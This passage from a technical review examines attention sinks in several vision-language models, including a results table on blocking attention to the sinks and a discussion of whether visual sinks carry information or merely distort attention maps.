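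| Model | Sinks' share of attention within the image | Length of their contribution, relative to the attention output | Text sink's share of the question's attention | Accuracy | Same answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70% | 11% | 57% to 67% | 73% to 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75% | 13% | 54% to 68% | 73% to 73% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29% | 3% | 44% to 65% | 71% to 68% | 94% |
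| Pixtral-12B | 77% | 16% | 40% to 51% | 50% to 50% | 97% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 120% | – | 68% to 65% | 85% |

In the first four models, the attention returned to the text sink and the answers hardly changed. The visual sinks have short value vectors that point in much the same direction as the text sink's, so moving attention from one to the other makes little difference. This explains why blocking attention was harmless in these models, which had another sink to receive it, but not for the null sinks in vision transformers, where the weight went to ordinary tokens.

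In the same layers, however, the text sink's contribution was 38% to 66% as long as the attention output vector. In these four models the sink is the first token, so with a fixed prompt format it adds the same vector for every image and question, though the amount can vary. It therefore behaves more like Fesser and colleagues' broadcast sinks than like a token that adds nothing.

The study found that the second and third claims both fail for visual sinks in these four models, since the tokens add little and the models don't need to attend to them. As with registers, a large share of attention doesn't show that a model needs a token's content. However, these models can do without the sink tokens, while the DINO models need at least some of their registers.

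### Misplaced attention or carriers of meaning?

Kang and colleagues (2025) treat the attention on visual sinks as misplaced and redistribute it over the rest of the image. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, attention to the relevant object increased by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL-8B and doubled or tripled in InternVL3.5-8B. Neither model became more accurate, and the answers changed more than they did after the key edit. This result counts against the idea that the sinks take attention the object needs, though two models and one kind of question aren't enough to dismiss the method.

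The sinks mislead people who read the attention map. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the most attended image token was never on the object before the edit. Afterwards it was on the object in 47% of images, although the object gained no attention. Zhang and colleagues used the maps to choose part of the image to enlarge and show the model again. Averaged over seven models and four benchmarks, this raised accuracy by 4.1 points with the edited maps and 2.9 with the raw ones. Attention among the other image tokens is evidently informative once the sinks no longer dominate the map.

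Luo and colleagues (2026), by contrast, think visual sinks carry meaning. The two views may concern different tokens or different tasks. Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish sinks that come from the vision encoder from those that form inside the language model, and *BOS Summary* reports that they found a trade-off between encoding the whole scene and preserving precise local evidence. A sink from the encoder could summarize the scene, like DINOv2's outlier patches, but would help little with questions about small details. Zhang and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence about such questions, but weaker evidence about tasks such as describing a whole scene.

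Gemma-4 is the clearest example of a model using its visual sinks. In most of its layers, a token can attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, and the question comes too late in the prompt to attend to the text sink. A few image tokens act as sinks instead, but their value vectors are of ordinary length. Their contribution to the attention output is about as long as the whole output or longer, which is possible because other contributions partly cancel it. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image so that the whole prompt fitted in the window, the image's share of the question's attention in the windowed layers fell from 51–60% to 14–19%.

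The second claim holds for Gemma-4's visual sinks, but the evidence on the other two is limited. The key edit changed 15% of Gemma-4-12B's answers but barely reduced the attention on its sinks, so it wasn't a clean test of presence. On another set of detailed photographs, the same edit hardly affected the model's predictions. No one has swapped the sinks' value vectors between images, so the sinks may supply information about the picture or, like most broadcast sinks in DINOv2, nearly the same vector for every image.
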